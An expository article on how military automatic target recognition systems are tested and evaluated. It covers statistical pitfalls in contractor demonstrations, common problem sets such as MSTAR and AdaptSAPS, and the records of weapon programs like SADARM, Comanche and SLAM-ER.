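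In the 1986 survey, Bhanu recommended 10 to 200 training samples for each combination of viewing direction, target class and scenario. Twelve directions, five classes and six scenarios would require between 3,600 and 72,000 images. One comparison of target-outlining methods that Bhanu cited used 51 images. Bhanu also found that classification studies generally included no statistical analysis of performance. More than twenty years later, Kerekes (2008) complained that researchers were still drawing ROC curves from very few targets and leaving out the error bars.

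The people running these tests had better statistical methods available. *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics* (Ross, 2001) showed how to calculate intervals for detection and false-alarm rates, and found that conventional methods could misstate the chance that an interval misses the true value by up to half. However, better formulas can't make up for testing on too few vehicles.

The absence of false alarms is even weaker evidence. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ per square kilometer, the chance of seeing none in an area of A square kilometers is e^(−λA). Setting this chance to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on λ of about 3/A. The company searched five square kilometers, so the bound is about 0.6 false alarms per square kilometer.

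Schachter calculates that verifying a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometer would require knowing where every vehicle is in an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which is not feasible. By the formula above, 3,000 square kilometers without a false alarm would be enough, but a recognizer that barely met the requirement would pass that test only one time in twenty.

### Choosing the threshold

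A developer can also choose which of a recognizer's strengths to show. Dougherty reported results from outside evaluators who tested several developers' radar recognizers on data withheld from the developers. The images had 0.3-meter resolution and showed 12 target types and 15 confusers, with various backgrounds, depression angles and vehicle configurations. Results were consistent across developers but depended heavily on the threshold.

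| Measure | Threshold for high detection | Threshold for few false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 90% | 50% |
| False alarms from clutter per km² | about 1 | 0.02 |
| Detected targets correctly named | 85% | up to 95% |
| Confusers called targets | 50% | 10% |

A brochure could truthfully advertise 90% detection, 95% correct identification and one false alarm in 50 square kilometers, even though no single setting gives all three. At the setting with 95% identification, the recognizer detects and correctly identifies fewer than half of the targets.

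The company also gains an advantage if it sets the threshold after seeing the test data. If it puts the threshold just below the lowest score among its five vehicles, it is certain to detect all five. A sixth vehicle drawn from the same population would have a one-in-six chance of scoring lower than all five and being missed. Lincoln Laboratory's 1993 recognizer passed every uncamouflaged vehicle because its threshold was set this way.

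### Choosing the ground

In 1986, Bhanu described the standard procedure as dividing a collection of labeled images so that the training and test sets represented similar scenarios. This measures how well a recognizer repeats what it has learned, and Bhanu added that both sets also had to represent the real world. When a company trains and demonstrates its recognizer on the same range, the two sets are similar but do not represent the real world. The collection at Redstone Arsenal had this weakness because it supplied both templates and test images, and the MSTAR chips show that even the grass around a vehicle can reveal its identity.

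Schachter writes that one competitor in a test may influence the site, the targets and even the performance requirements, while another may build the sensor and be able to tune it to its own recognizer. Schachter describes fairness as a scientific ideal, but says competing companies may each want an advantage.

Ratches saw a legitimate need on each side of the dispute over representative data. The evaluator has to make the test hard enough for soldiers to trust the result, and the developer has to know the scenario to design for it. Researchers were still studying how to sample operating conditions in 2024 (Zelnio, Garber and colleagues, *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance*).

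A ROC curve does not show whether a test site was easy. Risko, Thompson and colleagues (2011) objected in *Redefining automatic target recognition (ATR) performance standards* that the curve does not show how different the classes already were in the data.

A test range also makes distance easy to work out, which helps an infrared recognizer. Without a rangefinder, the computer often estimates distance by assuming flat ground, and Ratches warned that this can cause significant errors. For example, if a camera three meters above the ground views a tank one kilometer away on a one-meter rise, the computer will place the tank 1.5 kilometers away and calculate its length as 10.5 meters instead of seven. This error does not occur on a level range with surveyed positions.

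Even the sensor used in a test may differ from the one soldiers will use. Dougherty describes a program that collected a library of target signatures at great expense during development, then updated the sensor before production, and the recognizer performed worse with the new one. Schachter adds that tests may also leave out smaller effects, such as the aircraft's vibration and dead bugs on the window in front of an infrared camera.

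### Repairs between runs and excused misses

Engineers at a demonstration fix what goes wrong. Ratches attributes much of the progress in ATR to repeated cycles of testing, fixing and retesting. But once a developer has used a test to choose a fix, the score on that same test is no longer independent evidence.

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a recognizer on the same 50 vehicles. Each version has a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The best of the ten scores will average about 88%, even though all the versions are equally accurate. Dougherty wrote that developers set thresholds partly by experience and experiment, in a process that was generally not well understood, so an outsider would have trouble finding out how many versions they had tried. Schachter writes that a competitive test is unfair if some competitors make more attempts on the same data than others.

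Test rules can also exclude some misses from the score. They may excuse a recognizer for missing a "non-spec" target, such as one that is out of range, mostly hidden, under a camouflage net or half outside the image. Testers may also discard poor-quality frames. These rules make sense for finding faults in the algorithm, since no algorithm can recognize a tank that the camera did not record. But a crew in combat needs the sensor and the algorithm to work together.

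Scoring rules can raise a reported detection rate well above the rate a crew would get. In an invented example, a recognizer finds 50 of 60 clear vehicles and 20 of 40 that are hard to see, so the crew's rate is 70%. If the scorers excuse the 20 hard misses but keep the 20 hard hits, the reported rate is 70 out of 80, or 88%. If they remove all 40 hard vehicles, it is 50 out of 60, or 83%.

### False alarms that nobody counts

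Bhanu reported in 1986 that developers had claimed good classification on very limited data, but that the same efforts produced high false-alarm rates in practice. Part of the problem was that engineers had no standard definitions. They commonly counted false alarms per frame, though a frame can cover any amount of ground. A camera with a field of view half as wide and half as high will produce about a quarter as many false alarms per frame in the same landscape.

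Schachter describes several other ways the false-alarm rate can change while the recognizer stays the same. A rock that triggers a video recognizer for one second may count as one false alarm or as 30. If images overlap, adding up their areas counts some ground twice. If the company's demonstration had counted all its ground twice, it would have searched only 2.5 square kilometers, and the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would rise to 1.2 per square kilometer.

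Testers must also decide how to score the result when the recognizer marks a civilian version of a military truck. They can count the mark as a detection or a false alarm, or treat the truck as a "don't care" object that doesn't affect the score. If the range contains no such trucks, testers never have to make this choice. Dougherty wrote that most ATR development and testing failed to examine whether a recognizer could reject vehicles that were not targets.

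### An "excellent" test in space

The best-documented example of an outside review of a contractor's claim comes from missile defense. *Missile Defense* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), covers a June 1997 flight test. Boeing supplied an infrared sensor, and TRW supplied the software, which had to distinguish a mock warhead from decoys in space. The task resembles ATR, but without trees or rocks in the background.

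The contractors described the test as a "success" and the sensor's performance as "excellent". They also reported that the sensor often detected targets where there were none, had a low probability of detection and did not calibrate consistently in flight. Its cooling system did not reach the desired temperature. Experts from Utah State University later attributed the noise early in the flight more to the power supply than to the temperature.

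The claim that the software had identified the warhead came from a post-flight analysis based on about one-third of the target signals. Fox News, in *GAO: 1997 Missile Defense Test Was Flawed*, reported that about 12 seconds of data were used out of more than 60. TRW had also cut the reference data, which describe how each object should look, to match the signals it kept. An ATR developer would be doing roughly the same thing by keeping a third of the test images and then trimming the template library to fit them.

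The contractors put both facts in writing in April 1998, ten months after the flight. Officials said they had heard about them in August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of the conversation. GAO concluded that the project office could understand the main results and limitations from the reports taken together. It objected to words such as "excellent" because nobody had defined them and readers could interpret them differently.

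A group of scientists from federally funded research centers then tested the main parts of the software and got essentially the same results as TRW. But they used data from Boeing and TRW, and did not process the raw signals or build their own reference data. They could find mistakes in the software this way, but could not tell whether it would have worked on the other two-thirds of the signals. GAO therefore concluded that they had neither proved nor disproved the claim.

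Press coverage, by contrast, was too pessimistic. The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* said the prototype "couldn't distinguish" the warhead from decoys, but GAO's summary says that nobody had independently verified that it could.

### Developers' scores beside independent ones

No public record gives both a contractor's figure and an independent one for the same ground-target recognizer. The nearest comparison is between Lincoln Laboratory's test of the SAIP classifier and the sequestered tests that Dougherty reported, both at 0.3-meter resolution. SAIP identified 96% of targets correctly and misclassified 12% of confusers as targets. In the sequestered tests, at the high-detection setting, the figures were 85% and 50%. The recognizers in those tests misclassified 90% of roughly target-sized confusers as targets.

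The recognizers differed, and the sequestered tests had more kinds of confuser and partly hidden targets, so the gap reflects the difficulty of the tests as well as any optimism. False-alarm rates do not show the same pattern. The sequestered tests produced about one false alarm per square kilometer at 90% detection, which is between Lincoln Laboratory's own 1995 results of 0.11 with combined polarizations and 4.1 with a single polarization.

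A buyer's test can also show that a product with high capacity is inaccurate. The Longbow radar on Apache helicopters is known for being able to detect 128 targets at once. According to Defense News' *South Korea's Apache radars fail to recognize correct number of targets*, South Korea's procurement agency reported that software faults kept its Longbow radars from detecting targets properly. Both claims can be true because the figure of 128 describes only the radar's capacity.

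The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote in its report for 2004 that the reliability of military equipment in general appeared two to four times worse in operational tests than in development tests, and in some cases more than ten times worse. Reliability means how long equipment runs without breaking down, so these factors can't be applied to recognition scores. They do show that development tests can be optimistic for equipment other than ATR.

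### What a demonstration is good for

Demonstrations can still be useful. Officials told GAO that the 1997 flight was an experiment to reduce the risk of later flights. They wanted to know whether the sensor would work in space, whether it could detect small differences in infrared emissions and whether its calibration was accurate. They did not intend the flight to show that the sensor met its requirements or to decide a contract.

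An easy first test can also be deliberate. An independent panel advised the missile-defense program to leave decoys out of its early intercept attempts because hitting a warhead was hard enough. The program manager compromised by including one large balloon. If a first test combines every difficulty and fails, engineers may not learn which one caused the failure. Field tests are also easily disrupted. Schachter has seen dozens of participants sent home because one piece of equipment broke. Getting a sensor, computer and data link to work together in flight is an achievement, and a small demonstration is an inexpensive way to find out whether they do.

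Optimistic claims became a problem when a demonstration had to support a decision to buy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2001) describes ATR field tests as "limited in scope and duration". Officials planned to use simulation to widen the range of tests and increase confidence in the results, so that recognizers could move into production. The same program, funded at about $7.5 million a year, was also to provide assessments by an "honest broker". Dougherty also called for independent testing, arguing that developers are naturally too enthusiastic about their systems, especially when a sensor is new.

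A customer can often learn more from a failed demonstration than from a successful one. A recognizer that can't identify a tank in the open, at a known distance, on ground it has trained on, will probably do no better in a wood. A successful demonstration shows that the equipment works and that the recognizer can cope with at least one set of conditions. The customer can't use it to infer a detection rate for other vehicles or places, and learns almost nothing about false alarms unless the company included objects easily mistaken for targets and searched a large area.

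Contractors' results may still be useful to an independent evaluator. According to DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the test office plans to use contractor testing, among other sources, in its own operational assessments. To assess a recognizer, an evaluator would need the score of every run, including runs made before the last adjustment, along with the discarded frames, the threshold used in each run and the serial number of each vehicle.

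## What did the Automatic Target Recognizer Working Group and common tests change?

Even with a record of every run, an evaluator could not easily compare two contractors' recognizers, because each company used its own images and counted results in its own way. Bhanu wrote in 1986 that the evaluation of recognizers was in its infancy.

The Automatic Target Recognizer Working Group (ATRWG), a consortium of government and industry, dates from the 1980s, though its public page gives no founding year. The two main goals in its charter are to standardize image data formats and to establish uniform criteria for evaluating recognizers. Membership is limited to US citizens who work on a government contract and hold a security clearance.

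### Agreeing on what to count

Ratches and colleagues credit the Automatic Target Recognizer Working Group with the Defense Department's standard for image databases. A common format lets one laboratory's software read another's images and the record of what they show.

Uniform criteria required agreement on definitions, and small differences between them could change a score considerably. Suppose a test contains 100 vehicles, and a recognizer detects 80 and names 60 correctly. The definition that Bhanu described as normal in 1986 includes every target in the test, so the probability of correct classification is 60%. Schachter counts only the objects that the recognizer classified, which gives 75%.

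Testers also have to decide how close a mark must be to a vehicle to count as a detection. Schachter lists several rules, including one that accepts any mark on the vehicle and one that accepts any mark within a set distance of the vehicle's recorded position. Suppose a recognizer marks a tank's hot engine, three meters from the recorded position at the tank's center. Under the first rule, the mark counts as a detection. Under the second, with a limit of two meters, the same mark is a false alarm and the tank counts as missed.

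Evaluators at the Air Force Research Laboratory's COMPASE Center used terms closer to an analyst's work. The analyst chooses a target type for the mission, and the "cue correct rate" is the percentage of the recognizer's marks for that type that are correct. If the analyst asks for Scud launchers and 12 of the 20 marks are on Scud launchers, the rate is 60%. The center calls a confuser a "bad actor" if it causes an unusually large share of the wrong marks.

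Shared definitions still don't make scores comparable if the tests differ. Sadjadi and Bazakos (1991), in *Perspective on automatic target recognition evaluation technology*, reviewed 30 years of development and found that each generation of recognizers had its own evaluation methods. So a buyer would have had trouble telling how much of the change in scores between generations came from better recognizers.

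### Four kinds of performance

MSTAR's recognizer could predict how a vehicle would look in conditions that nobody had measured, which posed a new problem for evaluators. In *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts* (1997), Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues proposed four performance measures that depend on how the test data relate to the training data and to the conditions in the model.

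Suppose the developers have radar images of a T-72 with its turret facing forward, and their model can predict the image with the turret turned.

- Accuracy is performance under the training conditions, for example on new images of the tank with its turret forward.
- Extensibility is performance under conditions that the model covers but the training images do not, such as a turned turret.
- Robustness is performance under conditions outside both, for example when the crew has tied branches to the hull.
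- Utility is performance in the mix of conditions that users would meet on a real mission.

The invented scores below show why the distinction matters. On the test range, 80% of the tanks have their turrets forward, 10% have them turned and 10% carry branches. On the mission, the shares are 30%, 50% and 20%.

| Condition | Model-based recognizer | Template matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Turret forward | 92% | 97% |
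| Turret turned | 84% | 65% |
| Branches on the hull | 50% | 50% |
| Average on the test range | 87% | 89% |
| Average on the mission | 80% | 72% |

A program manager who saw only the average from the test range would choose the template matcher, which does worse on the mission. Developers can also use the separate scores to see what to fix.

The categories depend on the recognizer as well as the test image. A turned turret tests the extensibility of the model-based recognizer, but it tests the robustness of the template matcher because the matcher has no model to predict how the turned turret will look. An evaluator therefore has to know exactly what each developer trained on and modeled, and a company may prefer to keep that information secret.

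Ross and colleagues listed efficiency, scalability and "synthetic trainability" separately, as costs. A recognizer that can learn from simulated images saves its owner the expense of collecting real ones, even if it is no more accurate.

### Hidden images and how they wear out

MSTAR devoted significant resources to regular independent evaluations. In *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, Ross and Mossing (1999) described the lessons of the first three years, including a better understanding of how important independence was. An independent evaluator can choose test conditions that a developer might leave out because the recognizer handles them badly. The evaluator can also withhold the test images and run the software on them without letting the developer adjust it first.

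This protection weakens with repeated testing, even if the developer never sees an image. Suppose a recognizer with a true accuracy of 70% gets 140 of 200 sequestered images right. The developer makes 20 small changes, one at a time, and receives a new score after each. None improves the recognizer in general, but each is equally likely to add or remove one correct answer. By keeping the ten or so changes that add a correct answer and undoing the others, the developer raises the score to about 75%, although accuracy on new images is still 70%.

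An evaluator can slow this by limiting the number of attempts. Only new images fully restore the test, but Schachter writes that collecting data is often the main cost of developing a recognizer. He also warns that some competitors may already have seen part of the supposedly blind data.

Evaluators and developers can also disagree about how much developers should be told before a test. Schachter gives training on night images and testing on day images as a typical example of an unfair test. Schachter argues that all competitors should know the operating conditions and the proportion of each target type, because a crew knows whether it is dark and has intelligence about the enemy. MSTAR's evaluators could treat the same test as a measure of robustness. Schachter's argument is convincing for the time of day, but a crew will not know in advance that the enemy has covered its tanks with branches.

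### The honest broker and its problem sets

The Defense Department's technology assessment program gave the working group a larger role. The department planned to issue best practices for evaluation through the group. The program was also to serve as an "honest broker," testing competing recognizers and identifying the "best in class." The department based the program on a 1997 report by a task force of its advisory Defense Science Board.

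In November 2000, the Deputy Under Secretary of Defense for Science and Technology told the group to write guidelines for officially sanctioned problem sets. Merle, Reynolds and colleagues (2002), in *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments*, describe a problem set as a package for one or more military scenarios. It contains:

- training and test data that include both targets and clutter;
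- ground truth;
- a list of experiments that developers have to run;
- a standard method for analyzing the results.

Developers receive one set of data for building their recognizers and another for testing them. The government keeps a sequestered portion, which it uses to assess the state of the art and decide whether a recognizer is ready to leave the laboratory. The documentation also lists the operating conditions in the data, so a sponsor can see the conditions under which a recognizer was scored.

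Twenty-one people with experience on both sides of such tests wrote the paper. They included Mossing and Westerkamp from the MSTAR evaluations, Walters from the Army's terrain-board tests, and Schachter.

One radar problem set used images of several military vehicles taken by the Lynx, a commercially available radar for drones and crewed aircraft. The training data covered only a few operating conditions, and the test data covered more complex ones.

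Common data also let an evaluator detect smaller differences between recognizers. Suppose one recognizer identifies 160 of 200 vehicles correctly and another identifies 148. If they were tested on different images, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time between equally good recognizers. If they were tested on the same images, the evaluator can compare them image by image. Suppose only the first was right on 20 images and only the second was right on 8. Equally good recognizers would split those 28 images at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. This advantage disappears if one developer has had more practice on the test images.

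### What outsiders could obtain

The Defense Department distributed its problem sets to government, industry and universities through a website called the Virtual Distributed Laboratory. Two other collections were available to a wider audience.

The Air Force Research Laboratory posted AdaptSAPS, its adaptive problem set, on a public website in August 2003. Wise and colleagues designed it for recognizers that keep learning after deployment. In the recommended procedure, the recognizer starts with only 72 images of a single T-72 and 72 of easy clutter, such as grass or unbroken forest. It then works through ten "missions" of 120 image chips each. For each chip, it reports the probability that a target is present. The software then supplies the correct answer, as an analyst might in the field, so the recognizer can adjust before the next chip.

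The easiest mission has only T-72s and more of the easy clutter. The hardest has several types of combat vehicle, with trucks and a bulldozer as confusers and clutter such as small buildings. Wise and colleagues score each mission with the formula

(E + (1 − D)) / 2

where D is the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation of targets from other objects and 0.5 for guessing. E is the average gap between the probabilities that the recognizer reports and the share of chips that really contain targets. Lower scores are better.

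A recognizer could ignore the images and always report the share of targets among the chips so far, which is about 40% in most missions. Apart from chance variation, its E would be zero and its D 0.5, for a score of 0.25. A recognizer that separates targets much better, with a D of 0.8, gets the same score if its probabilities are off by 0.3. Wise and colleagues acknowledged that the measure was imperfect and asked users to suggest better ones.

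A developer gains less from memorizing fixed answers when a test rewards learning along the way. But AdaptSAPS had no sequestered data. Its images came from the public MSTAR release, so developers could study every chip beforehand, including the patches of grass that can reveal which vehicle is shown. Wise and colleagues removed the answers from the test files but had to rely on users not to exploit what they knew about the time and place of the MSTAR flights.

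For infrared, SENSIAC (2008), a military sensing information center, announced that a large image collection from the Army's night-vision laboratory would be available for unlimited public release from August 1, 2008, though users had to buy it. DSIAC, the Defense Department information center that later took over distribution, offers it as a 185-gigabyte download but has the final say on who receives it. The collection shows people, foreign military vehicles and civilian vehicles at various distances and angles, in visible light and mid-wave infrared. It comes with ground truth, weather records and a user's guide. Neither center mentions required experiments or a sequestered test in its description, so the collection gives researchers shared data but no common test.

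Much of the government's best data remained hard to obtain. Knight (2020), in *Infrared Imagery Datasets*, describes the Eglin Signature Data Center in Florida, one of the Defense Department's larger collections of infrared and radar signatures. It covers US and foreign vehicles, parked or running, at different times of day and against different backgrounds. Much of it is classified, and contractors need a government sponsor's endorsement to request any of it. Like the Army's public infrared images, even this data comes mostly from commercial sensors rather than the ones soldiers use.

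### How much the sets were used

In fiscal year 2001, the Air Force Research Laboratory led an exercise that used the first department-wide problem sets to benchmark radar recognizers, according to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2002). The department planned further sets for infrared, laser radar and hyperspectral sensors, the last of which record many narrow bands of color. The budget sheet gives no scores from the exercise.

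Standard problem sets were slow to come into wider use. *Automatic Target Recognition Update 2002* (Lupo, 2002), a briefing to a defense industry symposium, listed their "wide dissemination and USE" as unfinished business. Lupo, a scientist at the contractor Applied Research Associates, also wanted numerical ratings of each set's difficulty. The briefing includes a plan to hand the assessment program over to the services and agencies in fiscal year 2004, less than four years after the working group received its assignment.

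AdaptSAPS found some users quickly. By mid-January 2004, 41 people, including some outside the United States, had downloaded it from the Air Force site. In *Adaptive SAR ATR Problem Set (AdaptSAPS) Version 1.0*, Ross also offered the code through the website of MathWorks, which makes the software it runs on. It had been downloaded another 295 times from there. Many of those who answered a questionnaire were still experimenting and had no conclusions. *AdaptSAPS utility for adaptive ATR development and assessment* (Williams, Pachowicz and Leonard, 2004) describes how the contractor SAIC ran its own detector on the problem set to check the procedures and data.

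The public MSTAR images were much more widely used. By October 2003, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had listed about 150 publications that involved them. Easy access probably mattered more to researchers than official approval or a hidden test. One of the listed papers, from 1998, proposed standard experiments for the images, but nobody could require researchers to follow it, and researchers used many different versions of the experiments.

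The Army's infrared images also gave later researchers common data to work from. Mahalanobis and McIntosh (2019), in *A comparison of target detection algorithms using DSIAC ATR algorithm development data*, used them to test a neural network trained on different numbers of images. They rated the images' difficulty by the number of pixels on the target and its contrast with the surroundings. This partly provides the ratings Lupo wanted, but Rockwell's earlier results had shown that a vehicle can stand out clearly from its background and still be hard to identify.

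### From a test score to the field

Sequestered images gave a more trustworthy score, but few people could take the test or check the result. When the images were public, hundreds of researchers could compare methods, but they could also tune those methods to the test. The design of Merle and colleagues combined open development data with a hidden final test. This was a sensible answer to both problems, provided that the government kept replacing the hidden images.

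Even a fresh hidden test measures performance only under the conditions it contains. Schachter writes that a measured probability predicts future performance only as far as future data resemble the test data. To find out how well a problem set predicts field results, an evaluator would have to score a recognizer on the sequestered portion, then score it again, unchanged, in operational use. The public record contains no such pair of scores for any sanctioned problem set.

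The common test sets also did not end the disagreement over what to measure. In 2011, Risko and colleagues still considered the usual descriptions of performance inadequate for comparing algorithms.

The Air Force still had no independent body that had to approve a recognizer before purchase. In the 2005 study for its Scientific Advisory Board, Dougherty recommended creating one to test and certify both automatic and aided recognizers, modeled on the facility that already tested and certified inertial navigation systems. The study's government advisers included Westerkamp and Zelnio, who had helped define MSTAR's four measures of performance eight years earlier.

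## What happened when weapon and surveillance programs relied on automatic recognition?

By the time Dougherty proposed a certifying body in 2005, the services had already built recognizers into weapons. An Army artillery shell had failed its operational test, the Army had cancelled a helicopter that was to carry an aided recognizer, and the Navy had approved a missile that could find its own aim point. The recognizer was only one part of each weapon, so whether a weapon succeeded is weak evidence of how well its recognizer worked.

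### A shell that searched for its own targets

Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM) was a 155-millimeter artillery shell for destroying self-propelled howitzers and other lightly armored vehicles. According to DOT&E's *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)*, from the test office's report for fiscal year 1998, each shell released two submunitions over the target area. A parachute-like device slowed each one, and a second device then made it spin as it fell, so that its millimeter-wave and infrared sensors swept the ground. The submunition fired a metal slug at a vehicle if its onboard logic detected one, and was supposed to destroy itself if it detected nothing.

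The recognizer had to distinguish vehicles from the ground but did not have to identify their type, so its task was much narrower than that of a recognizer like SAIP's. However, nobody could check its decision before the weapon fired, and it had to find vehicles that their crews had hidden under nets or among trees.

GAO's *Sense and Destroy Armor* reports that the Army cancelled the last series of developmental tests in July 1993 because SADARM was not hitting enough targets to qualify for limited production. The Army then studied the failures and restructured the program. It also added tests with countermeasures and tests outside the desert, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Later results looked much better until the operational test.

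| Test | Range | Rounds fired | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, developmental | about 15 km | 13 | 11 hits |
| Spring 1996, developmental | 18 km | 9 | 8 hits |
| July 1997, reliability | about 18 km | 11 | 4 rounds released no submunitions |
| August 1998, operational | 19.4 km | 120 | fewer kills than required |

In 1997 the Army also fired SADARM in Arizona and Alaska, in rain, sun and snow, at vehicles protected by nets, earth banks and foliage. DOT&E concluded from these tests that a submunition could find and destroy vehicles in a variety of conditions if it worked and was over the target. A year later, after the operational test at Fort Greely, Alaska, DOT&E judged the weapon "not effective".

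The recognizer was probably not the main reason. The targets at Fort Greely stood in nearly the same arrangement as in the defensive tests there the year before, so the sensors faced a similar scene. The range and the method of aiming had changed much more. In 1997 the testers had aimed using wind measurements from the target area. In 1998 soldiers used the weather near their own guns, because in a war they would not know the wind over the enemy. If a submunition falls for 20 seconds and the wind over the target is 10 meters per second stronger than the gunners assumed, it will drift 200 meters off course. Its sensors may then never sweep across the howitzer, however accurate the recognizer is.

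The submunitions also failed more often at long range. Their reliability was 0.73 at 15 kilometers and 0.44 at 18, against a requirement of 0.80. If all 120 rounds in the operational test had released both submunitions, about 175 of the 240 would have worked at 15 kilometers and about 106 at 18. That drop would cut kills by about 40% even if the recognizer performed equally well at both ranges, provided the testers counted only breakdowns, not missed vehicles, as failures.

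Recognition may still have contributed. DOT&E was assessing countermeasures, wind and reliability as possible causes. Some of the targets in 1997 were simulators, whereas all those in the operational test were real vehicles. The Army's top acquisition officer, Lieutenant General Paul Kern, said in Aviation Week's *Test Confusion* that the results were "going to be confusing in the analysis".

According to Inside Defense, the manufacturer, Aerojet, later announced 16 hits from 12 rounds in a January test at Yuma, Arizona. That means 67% of the submunitions hit, compared with 42% in 1994. The increase suggests that the Army had fixed some of the faults, although the figure comes from Aerojet, which wanted to sell the shell.

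By then the program was short of money. Its estimated total cost had hardly changed between 1986 and GAO's review, but the Army had cut the number of munitions it planned to buy by about 68%, which roughly tripled the cost of each one. GAO also found that the Army's analysis did not fully support its claim that SADARM was the best way to destroy enemy artillery. These objections concerned the shell's price and purpose, and would have applied even if it had recognized targets perfectly. The Department of Defense's 2001 budget plans still included evaluating laser-radar algorithms for a successor, SADARM II.

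Weapons that didn't use automatic recognition failed in similar ways. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002* describes an error in how the Joint Standoff Weapon, a glide bomb, estimated the wind. Navy testers had recommended that the program office study the error, but the office took no action, and bombs missed their targets in Iraq in January 2001. DOT&E also complained that many immature systems of all kinds were reaching operational tests and often failing them.

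### Forty projectiles that looked for heat

The Air Force's Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which reached full production, had an even simpler recognition task. DOT&E's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)* describes a 1,000-pound cluster bomb for attacking formations of armored and support vehicles. The bomb releases ten submunitions, each of which throws four disc-shaped projectiles over the target area. When a projectile's infrared sensor detects the heat of a vehicle, the projectile fires at it.

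The Air Force approved full production in June 1996, a month after an operational evaluation found the weapon effective only when released at low altitude, in level flight or a shallow dive. The restriction was serious because pilots had to fly low over enemy armor, but it was not a failure of recognition. DOT&E attributed it to the dispenser that carried the submunitions, and the Air Force planned to add a guided tail kit so that pilots could drop the weapon accurately from higher up.

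The weapon could use such a simple sensor because the pilot chose where to drop it, and most hot objects in an armored column are likely to be targets. Each bomb carried 40 projectiles, so it could destroy several vehicles even if many of them missed. The same sensor would be a poor choice for a road with mixed traffic, because a bus with a warm engine also gives off heat.

The Air Force wanted an improved version to work better against countermeasures and find vehicles that gave off less heat for the sensor to detect, so it planned to add an active sensor, which sends out its own signal and measures what returns. Performance problems with the new sensor in technical tests delayed the program. DOT&E did not say whether the problems came from the hardware or from the logic that interpreted the signal.

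### Two programs with no published recognition scores

The Army began developing the Brilliant Antiarmor Submunition (BAT) in 1984 to track and destroy moving armored vehicles. In *Brilliant Antiarmor Submunition* (1997), GAO advised that a decision to start production that December would be premature because a crucial technical demonstration would not be finished in time. Its recommendation concerned the release of the submunitions, which comes before any recognition. GAO later questioned the requirements and affordability of what had become a $4 billion program, according to Inside Defense.

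The U.S. Army's *Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition (BAT)* (2004) shows that the budget for a new BAT seeker combining several sensors fell from $55.9 million in fiscal year 2003 to about $3 million in 2004 and nothing after that. None of these documents reports how often the weapon recognized a tank, so the loss of funding is not evidence that it recognized tanks badly.

The Army wanted the Comanche scout helicopter to find enemy forces and share their positions while staying hard to detect. Its aided recognizer was supposed to mark and classify targets for the two pilots. In De Maio and Becker's simulator experiment, pilots with a simulated recognizer had spent far less time exposed than those without one.

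The Comanche helicopter's targeting system was a known risk for most of the program. GAO's *Comanche Helicopter* warned in 1992 that, after a decade of development, the system was among the basic components that still posed technical risks. Nine years later, GAO's *Defense Acquisition* listed the helicopter's mission equipment, needed for target acquisition and other tasks, among the high-risk areas.

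The helicopter had other problems too. DOT&E's *Comanche (RAH-66)*, from its fiscal year 1999 report, reported five restructurings since the program began in 1983. The Army had cut the planned fleet from 4,292 aircraft to 1,213. The tail shook at certain speeds, and a reshaped part reduced the shaking but made the helicopter less stable. Nobody had run a dedicated operational test, and the first was not due until 2004.

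The entry for fiscal year 2003, also titled *Comanche (RAH-66)*, reports that the recognizer's performance on known terrain was "outstanding" in laboratory tests but could get worse in scenes with complex thermal and spatial clutter. This fits the Army's earlier results on the terrain board. The entry gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the size of the drop is unknown.

By the end of that fiscal year the two prototypes had made 530 flights, but the program planned to integrate most of the mission equipment's software only in the last year of development. Developmental tests of the engineers' solutions, including their solutions for the recognizer, were to begin in fiscal year 2005.

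The Army cancelled the Comanche helicopter on February 23, 2004. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the Army said the Comanche would need many upgrades to be viable on the battlefield, and that it would spend most of the program's money on its existing helicopters instead. It also planned to develop drones faster, since they could do the scouting with less risk. The recognizer may have added to the Army's doubts, but the stated reasons were much broader, and the cancellation came before any test that could have shown how well the recognizer worked in the field.

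### A missile that recognized a place

The Navy had more success with the Standoff Land Attack Missile-Expanded Response (SLAM-ER), whose recognizer did not need a description of the target's appearance. The missile uses satellite and inertial navigation to reach the target area, then sends infrared video to a pilot who may be more than 75 nautical miles (about 140 kilometers) away. The pilot selects the aim point on a cockpit display.

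Henry (2005), the Navy test pilot who ran most of the evaluations, explains in the master's thesis *The Role Of Simulation In The Test And Evaluation* that the missile's video was so poor that pilots often identified the target late. A better camera would have been expensive and risky to develop, so the Navy added a recognizer that another weapon already used.

The recognizer, which the Navy calls automatic target acquisition, works in four steps:

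1. Before the flight, a planner marks the aim point on a satellite image of the target area and loads the image into the missile.
2. Near the target, the computer takes frames from the infrared video, then rotates and scales both images so that it can compare them.
3. It searches for the position in which the two images match.
4. It marks the aim point on the pilot's display. The pilot can override the mark. If the pilot does nothing, the missile can steer to it at close range, provided that the computer rates the match as high-confidence.

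NAVAIR's *SLAM-ER Automatic Target Acquisition Takes Flight at NAS Pax River* explains that the match includes features well away from the target. Suppose the target is a small building under trees, 80 meters north of a road junction and 120 meters east of a pier. If the computer finds the junction and the pier in the video, it can work out where the building is even if the trees hide it.

This avoids most of the problems that recognizers have with vehicles. The computer needs one stored picture instead of a library of vehicle types, and a pier doesn't change shape the way a vehicle does when its turret turns or its crew adds fuel drums. The computer never has to reject a confuser, because the planner has already chosen the target. The method works only if the target is still where it was when the satellite took the picture.

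The Navy tested the recognizer in flight without launching a missile each time. One F/A-18 carried the missile under its wing along an attack route, while the pilot of a second aircraft watched the video from a distance and noted the range at which they could identify the target. The pilots did this with and without the computer's mark. This was a good test of whether the aid was useful because, as Henry pointed out, finding a solitary building in an open field is no help if pilots can already find it early enough. At Patuxent River, Maryland, the targets included hangars, a wharf and small buildings hidden by trees.

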